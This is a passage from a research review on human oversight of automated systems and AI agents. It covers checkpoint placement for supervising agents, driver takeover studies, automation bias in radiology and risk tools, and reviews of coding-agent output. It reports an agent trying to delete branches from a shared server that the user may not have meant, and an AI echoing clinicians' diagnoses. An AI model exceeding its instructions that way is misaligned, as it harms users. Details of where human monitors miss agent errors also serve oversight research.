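T(i, j) = C + P₀ × T*(j) + Σ Pₘ × [Dₘ + Fₘ + Rₘ + T*(m − 1)]

C is the time to confirm the result at step j. P₀ is the probability that no step since i has gone wrong, and T*(j) is the shortest expected time to finish the task from step j. The sum covers every step m where the first error could be. Pₘ is the probability that the first error is at step m, Dₘ is the time to find it, Fₘ is the time to explain the correction, and Rₘ is the time the agent needs to redo steps m to j. The user then carries on from the last correct step, m − 1. A computer can find the best set of checks by working backwards from the end of the task, where there is always a check.

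Each check uses up C, but frequent checks keep the search short and leave less work to redo. Errors accumulate quickly in long tasks. If an agent gets each step right 90% of the time, it completes a ten-step task without an error about 35% of the time.

To test the model, Zhou and colleagues asked 48 people from a university community to supervise a simulated agent that shopped online, edited images and played the cooking game. Each task had 8 to 16 steps. Everyone did each kind of task once with checks placed according to the model and once with a single check at the end.

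Tasks took 229 seconds on average with the recommended checks and 265 seconds with one check at the end, a difference of 13.5%. The recommended checks shortened the task by about 29% when the error came early and by 2% when it came in the middle, but lengthened it by 4.5% when the error came late. People needed 38% less time for each confirmation because they had fewer steps to consider. Of the 48 participants, 39 preferred the recommended checks.

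The experiment measured time, not how many errors people caught, though most participants thought the extra checks reduced errors. The model assumes that a user who checks a step always knows whether the work so far is correct, but in Anthropic's test, people missed most of the dangerous commands even though each one was on the screen. Six of each participant's seven tasks contained an error, so participants had much more reason to look closely than someone whose agent seldom fails.

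Most of the time saved was time people would otherwise have spent waiting, since the agent's own work took up 78% of the total. With a faster or more reliable agent, the same model would recommend fewer checks and save less time. Zhou and colleagues didn't compare the recommended checks with approving every step, so their experiment supports checking more than once but doesn't show how many checks would be too many.

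### What an extra checkpoint gains and costs

Combining the two studies gives a rough idea of when more checks stop being useful. Suppose an agent takes ten steps to register and pay a supplier, and each step has a 5% chance of going wrong. About 40% of tasks will contain at least one error. At 20 tasks a day, the agent makes about 1,000 errors in 100 days.

The bookkeeper can check after every step, after every second or fifth step, or only at the tenth. Each check covers all the steps since the previous one, and the latest step waits for approval. Suppose the bookkeeper catches 17% of errors in the first 50 requests of the day and 5% in the rest, as in Anthropic's test. With ten checks per task, for example, there are 200 requests a day, and the average catch rate is (50 × 17% + 150 × 5%) / 200 = 8%.

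| Checks per task | Requests per day | Average catch rate | Errors caught, out of 1,000 | Errors caught before the faulty step takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 200 | 8% | 80 | 80 |
| 5 | 100 | 11% | 110 | 55 |
| 2 | 40 | 17% | 170 | 34 |
| 1 | 20 | 17% | 170 | 17 |

If the bookkeeper can undo every mistake, checking once or twice per task catches twice as many errors as approving every step. Checking twice is better than checking once because it catches the same number of errors but leaves less work to redo. At ten seconds per request, approving every step would also take 33 minutes a day.

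The ranking reverses if every error does its damage immediately. A single check at the end then prevents damage only from the 17 errors it catches in the tenth step, while approving every step prevents damage from all 80 errors the bookkeeper catches. If a share f of errors do immediate damage, a single check catches 170 − 153f errors in time, so approving every step is better only if f is more than about 59%.

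The most important assumption is that the bookkeeper is as good at reviewing ten steps together as reviewing one. If a longer list halves the catch rate, a single check finds 85 errors instead of 170, hardly more than the 80 found by approving every step. The drop from 17% to 5% and its timing are also uncertain. If people stayed as alert after 200 requests as after 20, approving every step would catch as many errors as a single check, and sooner.

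The placement of checks can matter more than their number. If the first nine steps only prepare the payment and the tenth sends it, one check before the money leaves can stop any error that the bookkeeper recognises. Zhou and colleagues suggest mandatory checks for high-stakes actions, however reliable the agent is, and Anthropic still advises people to review important changes to live systems themselves. But someone has to know in advance which steps are dangerous, and these can look routine. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on a program). The agent tried to delete copies from the shared server, though the user may have meant only those on their own computer.

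## Driving studies of people who must take back control

The driver of a partly automated car may have to go from watching to steering within seconds, so driving research supplies much of the evidence on what happens when a person's position relative to the loop changes.

Most of this research concerns two of the levels of driving automation defined by SAE International, an engineering organisation. In partial automation (level 2), the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road and step in if something goes wrong. In conditional automation (level 3), the driver may read or watch a film until the car signals them to take over. A level 2 driver is supposed to be on the loop, while a level 3 driver is out of the loop by design and relies on the car's sensors to detect trouble in time.

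### Physical control and monitoring

*The “Out-of-the-Loop” concept in automated driving* (Merat, Seppelt and colleagues, 2019) presents definitions proposed by a working group of researchers and carmakers from Europe, North America and Japan. The definitions depend on whether drivers physically control the car and whether they monitor the driving situation. Drivers are in the loop if they do both, and on the loop if they monitor while the car drives. They are out of the loop if they aren't monitoring, even if they are steering.

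Merat and colleagues' definition differs from one based on causal role, such as Baum and Laux's. Someone who reads a text message while driving an ordinary car is causally in the loop, because the car can't follow the road without them, but Merat and colleagues would class them as out of it. A driver who must confirm each automated lane change is causally in the loop for that decision, but Merat and colleagues would class them as at most on the loop, because the car does the steering. The causal definition is more useful for working out what happens if the driver does nothing, while Merat and colleagues' is more useful for predicting whether the driver will notice a problem.

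Physical control may matter because steering helps drivers predict how the car will move. *Drivers use active gaze to monitor waypoints during automated driving* reports that people look further ahead when the car steers itself, and suggests they do this to make up for losing that help.

It is harder to tell whether a driver is monitoring the situation than whether they are physically controlling the car. Merat and colleagues say that looking at the road isn't enough, because the driver must also understand how the situation will develop. They also suggest that researchers can assume a driver was out of the loop if the driver responded worse to an impending collision than when driving manually. This risks the same circularity as explaining a missed error by "lost situation awareness", because the poor response is used as evidence of the state that is supposed to explain it.

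### Responding to an alarm

These studies usually measure takeover time, which runs from the alarm, or from the critical event if there is no alarm, until the driver intervenes. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The studies reported 520 average takeover times for different groups and conditions, ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds.

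Some of the studies compared two conditions directly, which gives a better idea of what makes drivers slower:

| Condition that made drivers slower | Average increase in takeover time |
|---|---|
| Only a visual alarm, rather than one with sound or vibration* | 1.41 s |
| More time available before the car reaches its limit | 1.35 s |
| Using a handheld device | 1.33 s |
| Eyes closed, rather than alert with no other task* | 1.19 s |
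| First takeover in the experiment, rather than the second | 1.00 s |
| No alarm, rather than an alarm | 0.58 s |
| Other traffic on the road* | 0.49 s |
| A visual task that leaves the hands free, rather than no task | 0.29 s |

*Based on five or fewer studies.

Drivers who have more time to take over use more of it, so a long takeover time doesn't necessarily mean they performed poorly. The longest average, almost 20 seconds, came from an experiment in which the alarm started a 60-second countdown. Drivers with time to spare may check their mirrors or adjust their seat before taking over. A short takeover time can be a bad sign, because drivers in a hurry may brake or steer too hard.

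The meta-analysis also allows a rough comparison between watching and looking away. Zhang and colleagues' statistical model predicts a takeover time of 1.62 seconds in partial automation and 2.15 seconds in conditional or higher automation, for an urgent situation with an audible alarm and a visual task. The model adjusts for urgency, handheld devices and several other differences. Half a second matters at motorway speeds, but the comparison is mostly between different experiments, which may have differed in other ways too.

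Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles, including the meta-analysis. They examined how much time the car should give the driver to take over, and did not calculate a new average. Experimenters' recommendations ranged from 5 to 15 seconds. Experiments often use 7 seconds, in which a car at 120 km/h travels about 230 metres. In the studies that Liang and colleagues compared, the recommended time averaged 6 seconds longer than drivers needed. They suggest that cars should predict each driver's takeover time and add a margin, since a few drivers need much longer than average. However, drivers who are warned too early may think it is a false alarm.

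In *Transfer from Highly Automated to Manual Control*, Schwarz, Brown and colleagues had 20 people answer trivia questions on a tablet while a simulated car drove itself. After the drivers took physical control, their driving took another 15 to 25 seconds to return to normal. A driver who takes over in three seconds may therefore avoid an obstacle but still be slow to notice the next one.

### Noticing the failure unaided

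An alarm alerts the driver to a problem, so takeover time after an alarm mostly measures how quickly people respond, not whether they can detect a failure. Failures are harder to catch when the car keeps driving without warning. Similarly, the bookkeeper is less likely to catch a payment that the agent sends to a criminal without flagging it than one that the agent marks as doubtful.

Only 34 of the 520 averages in Zhang and colleagues' data came from conditions without an alarm. Overall, these were slightly shorter than those with an alarm (2.40 seconds compared with 2.75), but when the same study tested both conditions, drivers were slower without an alarm. The overall averages were probably shorter because studies without alarms more often used partial automation, where drivers are supposed to be watching anyway. The averages also leave out drivers who never responded, which hides the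 worst failures of detection.

*Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* compares driving with watching more directly. In a simulator, drivers began to respond to hazards significantly later when the car was driving than when they drove themselves, and had less time left before a collision. They generally first looked at the hazards about equally soon in both cases, and the one significant difference may have been due to chance. The delay therefore seems to have arisen mainly after drivers had seen the hazard.

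On real roads, drivers often intervene without being asked. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers using partial automation. Excluding unclear cases and planned manoeuvres, such as turns and lane changes, left 6,206. When drivers took over by braking or steering, they began before the system switched off in 65.6% of cases. Simulator studies that measure how quickly drivers respond to an alarm miss this behaviour.

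Wang and Zhou also modelled how people braked after taking over, then applied the model to the period before the takeover. Takeovers were more likely when the car was closing on the vehicle ahead faster, relative to the remaining distance, than the model predicted for a human driver. This fits Wickens and Kessel's theory that people detect a fault by comparing what a system does with what they expect. The drivers may have been comparing the car's behaviour with how they would have driven.

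Taking over did not remove the danger immediately. In 2,031 cases the car was still closing in on the vehicle ahead when the system switched off. In 78.5% of these, the time left before a collision fell lower in the five seconds after the switch-off than in the five seconds before. A car that is closing in on another needs time to slow down, so this drop doesn't mean that the drivers made things worse. For the same reason, a driver has to notice the problem well before the last moment at which braking could still work.

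The records can't show how well drivers notice failures, because they include only takeovers. A driver who overlooked a problem and was lucky would not appear in them.

### Seeing the obstacle and hitting it

The clearest evidence that drivers supervising automation can hit an obstacle they are looking at comes from a test track in Sweden. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) ran three experiments with 106 drivers who supervised a highly reliable automated car. After 30 minutes, the car in front suddenly left the lane and revealed an obstacle. Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021) later analysed two of the experiments in more detail in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*. In those two experiments, 21 of 76 drivers (28%) hit the obstacle while looking at it.

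The obstacle was either a rubbish bag or an inflatable car. Drivers could first see it about 11 seconds before they would reach it, but the car in front soon hid it again until about three seconds before impact. The test car neither braked nor gave a warning. The researchers had told the drivers that the system had limits, including with objects in the lane, and that they should intervene whenever necessary. Sixty of the drivers had received classroom training on this. Reminders during the drive kept the drivers' eyes on the road and, in one group, their hands on the wheel.

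Requiring drivers to keep hold of the wheel made no clear difference. Nine of the 30 drivers who had to hold it crashed (30%), as did 12 of the 46 who didn't have to (26%), and the requirement didn't make drivers steer earlier. Drivers were also about as likely to hit the inflatable car as the bag, so they probably didn't crash mainly because a bag looked harmless.

Victor and colleagues attribute the crashes to drivers seeing the obstacle but mistakenly expecting the car to deal with it. Of the 21 drivers who crashed, 95% said afterwards that they had expected the automation to act, and all reported high trust that it would handle the obstacle. None of the 26 drivers with low trust crashed.

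The timing of the drivers' reactions supports this explanation. Drivers with high and low trust both first looked surprised about seven and a half seconds before reaching the obstacle. But the median driver with high trust began to steer only 1.1 seconds before reaching it, compared with 1.9 seconds for the median driver with low trust. Similarly, drivers showed surprise about two seconds earlier when the obstacle was a car rather than a bag, but didn't steer measurably earlier. About half of those who crashed never steered. A study that reported only average takeover times could have left these drivers out of its results.

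Pipkorn and colleagues suggest that people act when what they see departs from what they predict. A driver who expects the car to avoid an obstacle isn't alarmed as the car approaches it, because the view would be the same just before a working system steered away. By the time the driver can tell that the system isn't going to steer away, it may be too late to avoid the obstacle. The bookkeeper could likewise look straight at an unfamiliar account number and approve the payment, assuming that the agent has checked the number against the contract.

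Trust doesn't fully explain the crashes, since 25 of the 46 drivers with high trust avoided the obstacle. Among drivers with high trust, those who crashed tended to show surprise later than those who didn't, although the difference was not significant after correction for multiple tests. Earlier inattention may have contributed, because 70% of the drivers who crashed had spent relatively little time looking at the road ahead during the previous half hour. The drivers rated their trust only after the event, when those who had crashed had a reason to say that they expected the car to stop.

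Still, the experiment shows that a driver can look at an obstacle, have time to avoid it and fail to act. Some of the drivers who crashed were watching the road and holding the wheel. A system that checks only those two things can't detect whether drivers know that they need to intervene.

Holding the wheel may be more useful for other failures. Pipkorn and colleagues cite a study by Llaneras and colleagues in which a car drifted out of its lane without alerting the driver. Drivers intervened more successfully if the car made them hold the wheel after they ignored reminders to watch the road. This fits the rule from the flying experiments that control helps when it provides cues to the failure. A driver might feel the car begin to drift, but would feel nothing unusual as it drove straight towards a rubbish bag.

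### Months without a failure

All 76 drivers were using the automation when they met the obstacle, so the experiment can't show how many would have hit it when driving themselves. A safety driver sat in the back seat and the only other traffic was the car in front, so the drivers had fairly good reason to assume that nothing terrible would happen. In simulators the danger is smaller still, and Zhang and colleagues note that this could make people respond more slowly than on the road.

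Real takeovers seem to be faster than simulated ones. Liang and colleagues cite 1,143 cases from four manufacturers, whose average takeover times had a mean of 1.14 seconds, less than half the meta-analysis figure. But the manufacturers' drivers may have been more practised or more alert than ordinary car owners, so the gap doesn't show how much simulators overstate takeover times.

A larger problem is that crashes come from the slowest responses, which small experiments rarely capture. If one driver in 100 fails to respond at all, an experiment with 20 drivers has an 82% chance of including no one who fails. Many experiments also test the same people repeatedly, and the meta-analysis found that people take back control about a second faster the second time.

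Most importantly, a half-hour session cannot reproduce months of driving in which the car has never needed help. Theories of complacency predict that drivers with that experience will check on the car less, and Victor and colleagues' results suggest that those who do look may be more confident that the car will act. Accidents such as the 2018 crash of an Uber test car give some evidence about long periods of supervision, but only from cases that ended badly. For this reason, Merat and colleagues called for research on long-term use and real roads.

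We can learn little about this situation even from Wang and Zhou's large collection of takeovers on real roads. The 16,446 takeovers, including those for turns and red lights, came from 2,585 drives, an average of about six per drive. Drivers who intervene that often get regular practice and regular reminders that the car has limits, and a better system would give them less practice and fewer reminders.

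## Experiments on reviewing a single AI judgement

A radiologist may read a scan that an AI system has already rated, and a loan officer may see a computed risk score before deciding on an application. Both people are in the loop by Baum and Laux's definition, because they make the decision. Their position also depends on whether they judge before seeing the machine's answer, see it alongside the evidence, or only confirm or change it. Theories of passive processing and anchoring predict that people who judge first will catch more of the machine's errors, because they have their own opinion to compare with its answer.

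### Missed events and bad advice

The early experiments on automation bias distinguished two kinds of error. People make omission errors when they miss an event because the machine doesn't report it, and commission errors when they follow the machine's wrong advice even though other evidence contradicts it.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, gave students a simulated flight task. Some had a very reliable but imperfect computer that monitored the systems and recommended actions, and the others had only the instruments. Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) reports that 40 of the 80 students had the computer. Those students made errors of both omission and commission, and they did worse at monitoring than the students without it.

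In a follow-up experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that training people about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors, and that crews of two made both kinds as often as people working alone. One likely reason the training didn't reduce omission errors is that nothing prompts people to look when the automation is silent, whereas advice gives them something to check.

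Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested airline pilots and found that telling them they were accountable for their performance made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automation more and make fewer errors, but they may have been more careful people anyway. Some pilots also falsely remembered seeing confirming instrument readings, so reviewers' later accounts of what they checked are unreliable.

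Earlier experiments used simple aids from the 1990s. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) examined the same question with medical AI. In the study, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast scan looks. Each scan came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system, but the system was fictitious. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

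| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists gave the wrong rating for more than half of the scans with a wrong suggestion. The gap between the columns overstates the harm from bad advice, because good advice probably raised the figures in the first column. Ratings that were only one category off also counted as wrong, though an error that small might not have changed the patient's treatment.

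Tests with real AI systems have more favourable results, because the systems are often right. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), radiologists looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in the brain's blood vessels. They found 97% with AI and 88% without it, and needed about a quarter less time with AI. Inexperienced radiologists improved most, from 69% to 100%. They also correctly cleared fewer healthy patients (66%, down from 81%), though this drop could be due to chance. Even if the drop was real, the AI may have done more good than harm for these radiologists, since a missed aneurysm can be fatal.

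### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) directly tested the effect of seeing an AI's answer before or after making one's own judgement. In the first experiment, 150 people in Spain read witness statements in three criminal cases and rated the probability of guilt as high, medium or low. A fictitious AI gave the right rating in two cases and the wrong one in the third. Half of the participants rated each case before seeing the AI's answer. The others first confirmed or changed the AI's answer and then gave their own rating.

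In the case the AI got wrong, 66.2% of those who judged first gave the right rating, compared with 36.8% of those who had already seen its answer. When the AI was right, 35.1% of those who judged first rated both cases correctly, compared with 63.2% of those who had seen its answer. Seeing the AI's answer first seems to have made people more likely to agree with it, whether it was right or wrong.

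A second experiment, with 260 people and nine clearer cases, confirmed the harm from wrong answers but found no clear benefit from right ones, presumably because people could solve these cases without help.

People who judged before seeing the AI's answer formed better opinions, but the benefit didn't last. After they saw the AI's wrong answer, only 43.2% gave the right final rating, which was not significantly better than the 34.2% among people who saw the AI's answer from the start. Of the 74 who judged first, 32 were right in the end and only 10 agreed with the AI, so the other 32 must have settled on "medium". They seem to have noticed the conflict and compromised. Agudo and colleagues suggest that a third person should examine such disagreements, which would require keeping a record of the first opinion.

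The benefit did last in a more recent experiment, *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (Yan, 2026). Trainee teachers at a Chinese university received 12 classroom scenarios, each with a recommendation that GPT-4 had drafted and Yan had edited. Half of the recommendations were deliberately misleading. Participants chose a teaching plan and a reason for it, and an answer counted as right only if both matched the experts' choice.

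When the advice was misleading, the odds of a correct final answer were 1.9 times as high for people who had judged first. When the advice was good, their odds were 0.82 times as high, with a plausible range of 0.60 to 1.13. Having to give a reason may have made them less willing to abandon their first answer than Agudo's participants, who only had to confirm or change a rating.

People who reject more misleading advice may not be better at spotting errors. Langer, Baum and Schlicker suggest asking whether each feature of the task, the system or the person affects sensitivity (how well people tell right answers from wrong ones) or the decision criterion (how strongly they must suspect an error before rejecting an answer). If making their own judgement before seeing the AI's only lowers the criterion, people will also reject more right answers.

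*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Wilson and Fisher, 2022) found a similar pattern among 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays. Those who recorded a provisional decision before seeing the AI's findings agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. Yan's results are more encouraging because the gain on misleading advice was larger than the apparent loss on good advice.

Whether judging first improves overall accuracy also depends on how often the machine is wrong. Suppose people who see the advice first answer correctly 40% of the time when it is misleading and 80% of the time when it is good. With Yan's odds ratios, judging first would change these figures to about 56% and 77%. Overall accuracy would then improve only if more than about one in six recommendations were misleading, and in Yan's experiment half of them were.

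The order can affect the AI's output too. In *From tool to teammate*, by Everett, Bunning, Chen and colleagues, 70 clinicians diagnosed cases with conventional resources or with an AI system that gave its assessment before or after they gave theirs. The system then compared the two and pointed out where they differed. Accuracy was 85% when the AI went first, 82% when the clinician did, and 75% with conventional resources.

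The AI was supposed to reason independently even when it went second, but it often repeated what the clinician had written. The Brighter Side of News' *Chatbots outperform doctors in diagnosing many diseases, study finds* reports that, in a sample of 58 cases, the AI's diagnoses fully overlapped with the clinician's three diagnoses in 48% of cases when it went second and 3% when it went first. An AI that repeats the clinician's diagnoses can't catch the errors in them. To get two independent opinions, designers have to keep the clinician and the AI from seeing each other's diagnoses until both have finished.

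### When the first reader is a machine

Many European breast screening programmes have two radiologists read each mammogram. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026) examined what happens if AI replaces the first radiologist. Four radiologists acted as second readers for 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. The marks already on each mammogram came from either a commercial AI system or one of five other radiologists, chosen at random. In half of the cases, the researchers told the second readers whether the marks came from the AI or a radiologist.

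The final decision was right for 80.8% of breasts when the AI had read first and 85.0% when a radiologist had. But alone, the AI was right for only 74.0%, compared with 84.5% for the radiologists, mainly because it raised more false alarms. Second readers therefore improved accuracy by 6.8 percentage points after an AI reading and 0.5 points after a radiologist's. When the researchers adjusted for whether the first reading was right, the odds of a right final decision were about twice as high after an AI reading as after a radiologist's. Second readers also corrected more errors when they knew whether the first reading came from the AI or a radiologist.

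In Sossavi and colleagues' data, the second readers overturned 213 of 446 wrong first readings (48%) and 68 of 1,314 right ones (5%). These counts give a sensitivity to errors (d′) of about 1.6. The second readers corrected a larger share of false alarms (193 of 394) than of missed cancers (20 of 52), but with so few missed cancers this difference could be due to chance. They also dismissed 13 cancers that the first reader had correctly marked, so the second reading added seven cancers overall.

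These radiologists had good reason to be suspicious. They had read a summary of the AI's performance and common mistakes beforehand, and cancer was far more common than in ordinary screening. Many of the AI's false alarms were also easy to recognise. Second readers corrected 63% of the false alarms caused by large, harmless calcium deposits, but only 21% of those caused by benign lumps. The study is therefore evidence that radiologists can overrule an AI whose weaknesses they know, but not that they will notice a rare error by one they trust.

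### Adjusting a prediction

A reviewer who engages with the machine's judgement can still make it worse. In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) asked 292 people in Switzerland, mostly students, to predict how American school pupils had ranked in a national maths test. Participants saw nine facts about each pupil and chose whether to get an estimate from an algorithm or from another person. The two estimates were almost identical, and participants knew that both sources were equally accurate on average. For some participants the estimate automatically became their answer, while others could adjust it.

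People chose the algorithm 66% of the time if they had to accept its estimate, and 7 percentage points more often if they could adjust it. Their final predictions were off by an average of 18.0 percentile ranks when they could adjust the estimate, compared with 17.4 when they couldn't. The loss of accuracy is small, but there was no sign in this experiment that human review improved accuracy. People who could adjust the estimate were also more confident in their answers.

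Participants changed 63% of the estimates, so rubber-stamping doesn't explain the result. But they adjusted the estimates with the largest errors slightly less often than the others (60% versus 64%), and changed them by less when they did adjust them.

The participants had little chance of recognising the large errors, because they were given the same facts that the algorithm used. The profile might not have shown that a pupil from a group with low average scores had done brilliantly. A teacher who knew the pupil could have corrected the estimate. Sele and Chugunova note that the result may depend on the reviewer's expertise and information. Their experiment is therefore a good argument against letting people adjust an estimate when they have no information beyond what the algorithm used, but a weaker argument against human review in general.

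### When a reviewer improves on the machine

The hit and false alarm rates show when a reviewer helps. Suppose that a decision has two possible answers and that the machine is right with probability a. The reviewer overturns a share H of its wrong answers and a share F of its right ones. The final decision is then right with probability

a × (1 − F) + (1 − a) × H

This is higher than a only if

H / F > a / (1 − a)

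To improve accuracy, a reviewer must be more than three times as likely to overturn a wrong answer as a right one if the machine is right 75% of the time, and more than 99 times as likely if it is right 99% of the time. Sossavi's second readers were about nine times as likely, so they improved on first readings that were right 75% of the time. At the same rates, they would have reduced the accuracy of any first reader who was right more than about 90% of the time. But reviewers may object less often to a machine they know is accurate, and an organisation may accept some unnecessary corrections if missed errors are much more harmful.

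This condition helps explain the results of the largest review of the subject. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments that each measured the performance of people alone, AI alone, and the two together. On average, the two together did about 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, but still did better than people alone.

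The main predictor was whether the person or the AI was better at the task alone. Where people were better, the two together tended to do better than either alone. Where the AI was better, adding people tended to reduce its accuracy. *When Combinations of Humans and A.I. are Useful* (Clark, 2024) gives the example of spotting fake hotel reviews: the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55%, and the two together 69%. When identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. People who know a subject well are presumably better at telling when the AI is wrong.

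Combinations of people and AI tended to lose accuracy when making decisions but to do better when creating content. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no clear difference.

"The better of the two" is a demanding standard, because an organisation may not know in advance whether its staff or its AI system will be more accurate. The experiments date from January 2020 to June 2023, when AI was much weaker. If AI now outperforms people on more tasks, the pattern Vaccaro and colleagues found implies that human review will reduce accuracy on more tasks too, unless the reviewers have information that the AI lacks.

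### How a Swedish trial moved the radiologists

A large trial in the Swedish breast screening programme got a much better result by changing where the radiologists spent their time. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI support. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the main results after two years of follow-up.

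In the AI group, the system gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read mammograms with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10, which made up a tenth of the total. For scores of 8 and above, the system could also mark suspicious areas. These marks were hidden at first, and radiologists were told to switch them on only after reading the images (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*). For the 1% of mammograms with the highest risk, radiologists were to call the woman back for further tests unless the alarm was obviously false.

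| | AI support | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women included in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings | about 82 | about 93 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

In the trial, radiologists using AI found more cancers with 44% fewer readings and no more false alarms. The AI read every mammogram first, and its score determined how many radiologists would read it. They could see this score throughout, but they judged the images before seeing the AI's marks. According to Lång, Josefsson and colleagues' (2023) *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, an earlier report on the trial, the second radiologist could also see the first one's assessment,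 as was normal in the region. The radiologists' judgements were therefore less independent than if each had judged the images before seeing the score or another radiologist's assessment.

The new arrangement also changed how common cancer was among the mammograms each radiologist read. Lång and colleagues cite earlier studies in which 87–90% of the cancers found at screening had a score of 10. If the same was true in the trial, about one in 18 of the mammograms read by two radiologists contained a detectable cancer, compared with about one in 1,200 of those read by only one. People find targets more easily when they are common, so this may have helped with the high-risk mammograms. The arrangement would also make a cancer with a low score harder to catch, because only one radiologist read the mammogram, knowing that the AI had rated it as low-risk. The trial suggests that this loss was smaller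 than the gain elsewhere.

The difference between 80.5% and 73.8% comes mainly from the 76 additional cancers found by screening with AI. Only about 11 fewer cancers appeared between screenings, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Most of the additional cancers would therefore probably not have caused symptoms within two years. Some might never have done so, and finding those could lead to unnecessary treatment. However, Hernström and colleagues report that most of the additional cancers were small invasive tumours and that the least aggressive pre-invasive cancers did not increase. Finding small invasive tumours early may well be useful, but the trial did not measure whether it saved lives.

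The trial also tested the whole arrangement at once, so it can't separate the effects of the risk scores, the hidden marks and the recall instruction. It didn't measure how often the radiologists corrected the AI. They may have overlooked many of its errors even though the combined system found more cancers, so the result is compatible with automation bias.

Another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, kept the radiologists' and the AI's judgements more separate. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (2026) says that two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's results. If the AI's score was high enough, the case went to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had been suspicious. Two radiologists and the AI found 269 cancers, compared with 250 for the two radiologists alone. This arrangement preserves independent opinions, but it doesn't reduce the number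 of initial readings.

### Whether oversight rules demand an ability that people lack

Ben Green argued in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022) that people often can't provide the oversight these policies require. Governments may adopt an unreliable algorithm because an official reviews its output, even though the official can't tell when it is wrong. The official may then take the blame for its errors. Green thought that before using an algorithm, an agency should have to justify using it at all and produce evidence that people can oversee it as planned.

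The experiments by Dratsch, Agudo, Sele and their colleagues support Green's pessimism about reviewers who see the machine's answer first or have no information that it lacks. But Sossavi's second readers corrected almost half of the errors and did little damage. Their results count against assuming that people can't oversee algorithms, but not against Green's proposal, because an agency could run the same kind of test on its own staff.

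Another reply is that catching errors is only one reason to involve a person. *Humans in the Loop*, a legal article, distinguishes nine roles, including correcting the system's output and acting as a backstop if it fails. It argues that lawmakers should decide which role they want a person to fill and regulate the person and machine as one system. For example, a person might owe a defendant an explanation even if they never improve a decision. That is a good reason to keep people involved, but it doesn't support a policy that promises fewer errors.

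Agudo and colleagues suggest reversing the roles, so that the person decides and the AI gives a second opinion, with someone else settling disagreements. People would then not have to supervise the AI, but this only helps if the AI is accurate and doesn't just repeat the person's view. In Everett and colleagues' trial, the AI often did repeat it.

Officials often use such systems without the evidence that Green wants. Agudo and colleagues modelled their experiments on RisCanvi, a tool that estimates how likely prisoners in Catalonia are to reoffend. Officials disagree with it 3.2% of the time. Of the people it rates as high-risk, 18% go on to reoffend, but the other 82% aren't necessarily errors, because a high-risk group can reoffend more than average even if most of its members don't reoffend. To find out whether officials improve on the tool, Catalonia would have to compare the tool's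 predictions with the outcomes for prisoners whose ratings officials changed.

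## Experiments on reviewing an AI agent's finished work

Someone who checks an agent's finished work sees the product of many decisions that they did not make and often did not watch, while someone who checks a single AI judgement can usually look at the scan or case file it was about. If the agent's work takes effect only once the reviewer accepts it, the reviewer is in the loop for that last decision after being out of the loop for all the earlier ones.

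An error in finished work can be visible, as when a program crashes or fails a test, or silent, when the work passes the checks shown and no warning appears. Most of the evidence comes from programming, where researchers can establish whether the work is correct.

### Visible failures and silent defects

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 programmers six short Python tasks each. In each task, the participant asked a coding agent to write a function, which the agent put straight into the file. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. They also had to run supplied checks, which the researchers had told them covered only basic functionality.

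Each participant received two correct functions, two with a silent defect, and two with a visible failure. When the failure was visible, the supplied checks failed and a comment pointed to the problem. Participants couldn't hand over their work until the checks passed, so the visible-failure tasks mainly tested whether they could repair an error they already knew about.

With silent defects, they had to find the error themselves. They fixed 28 of 71 (39%), and the rate depended heavily on the defect:

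| What the function should do | Planted silent defect | Fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Merge overlapping class times | Also merges classes that are back to back | 1 of 12 |
| List who attended each class | Drops members from their second class | 3 of 12 |
| Report each machine's current status | Keeps the first reading instead of the latest | 4 of 12 |
| Build a waiting list | Keeps the request listed first instead of the earliest one | 5 of 11 |
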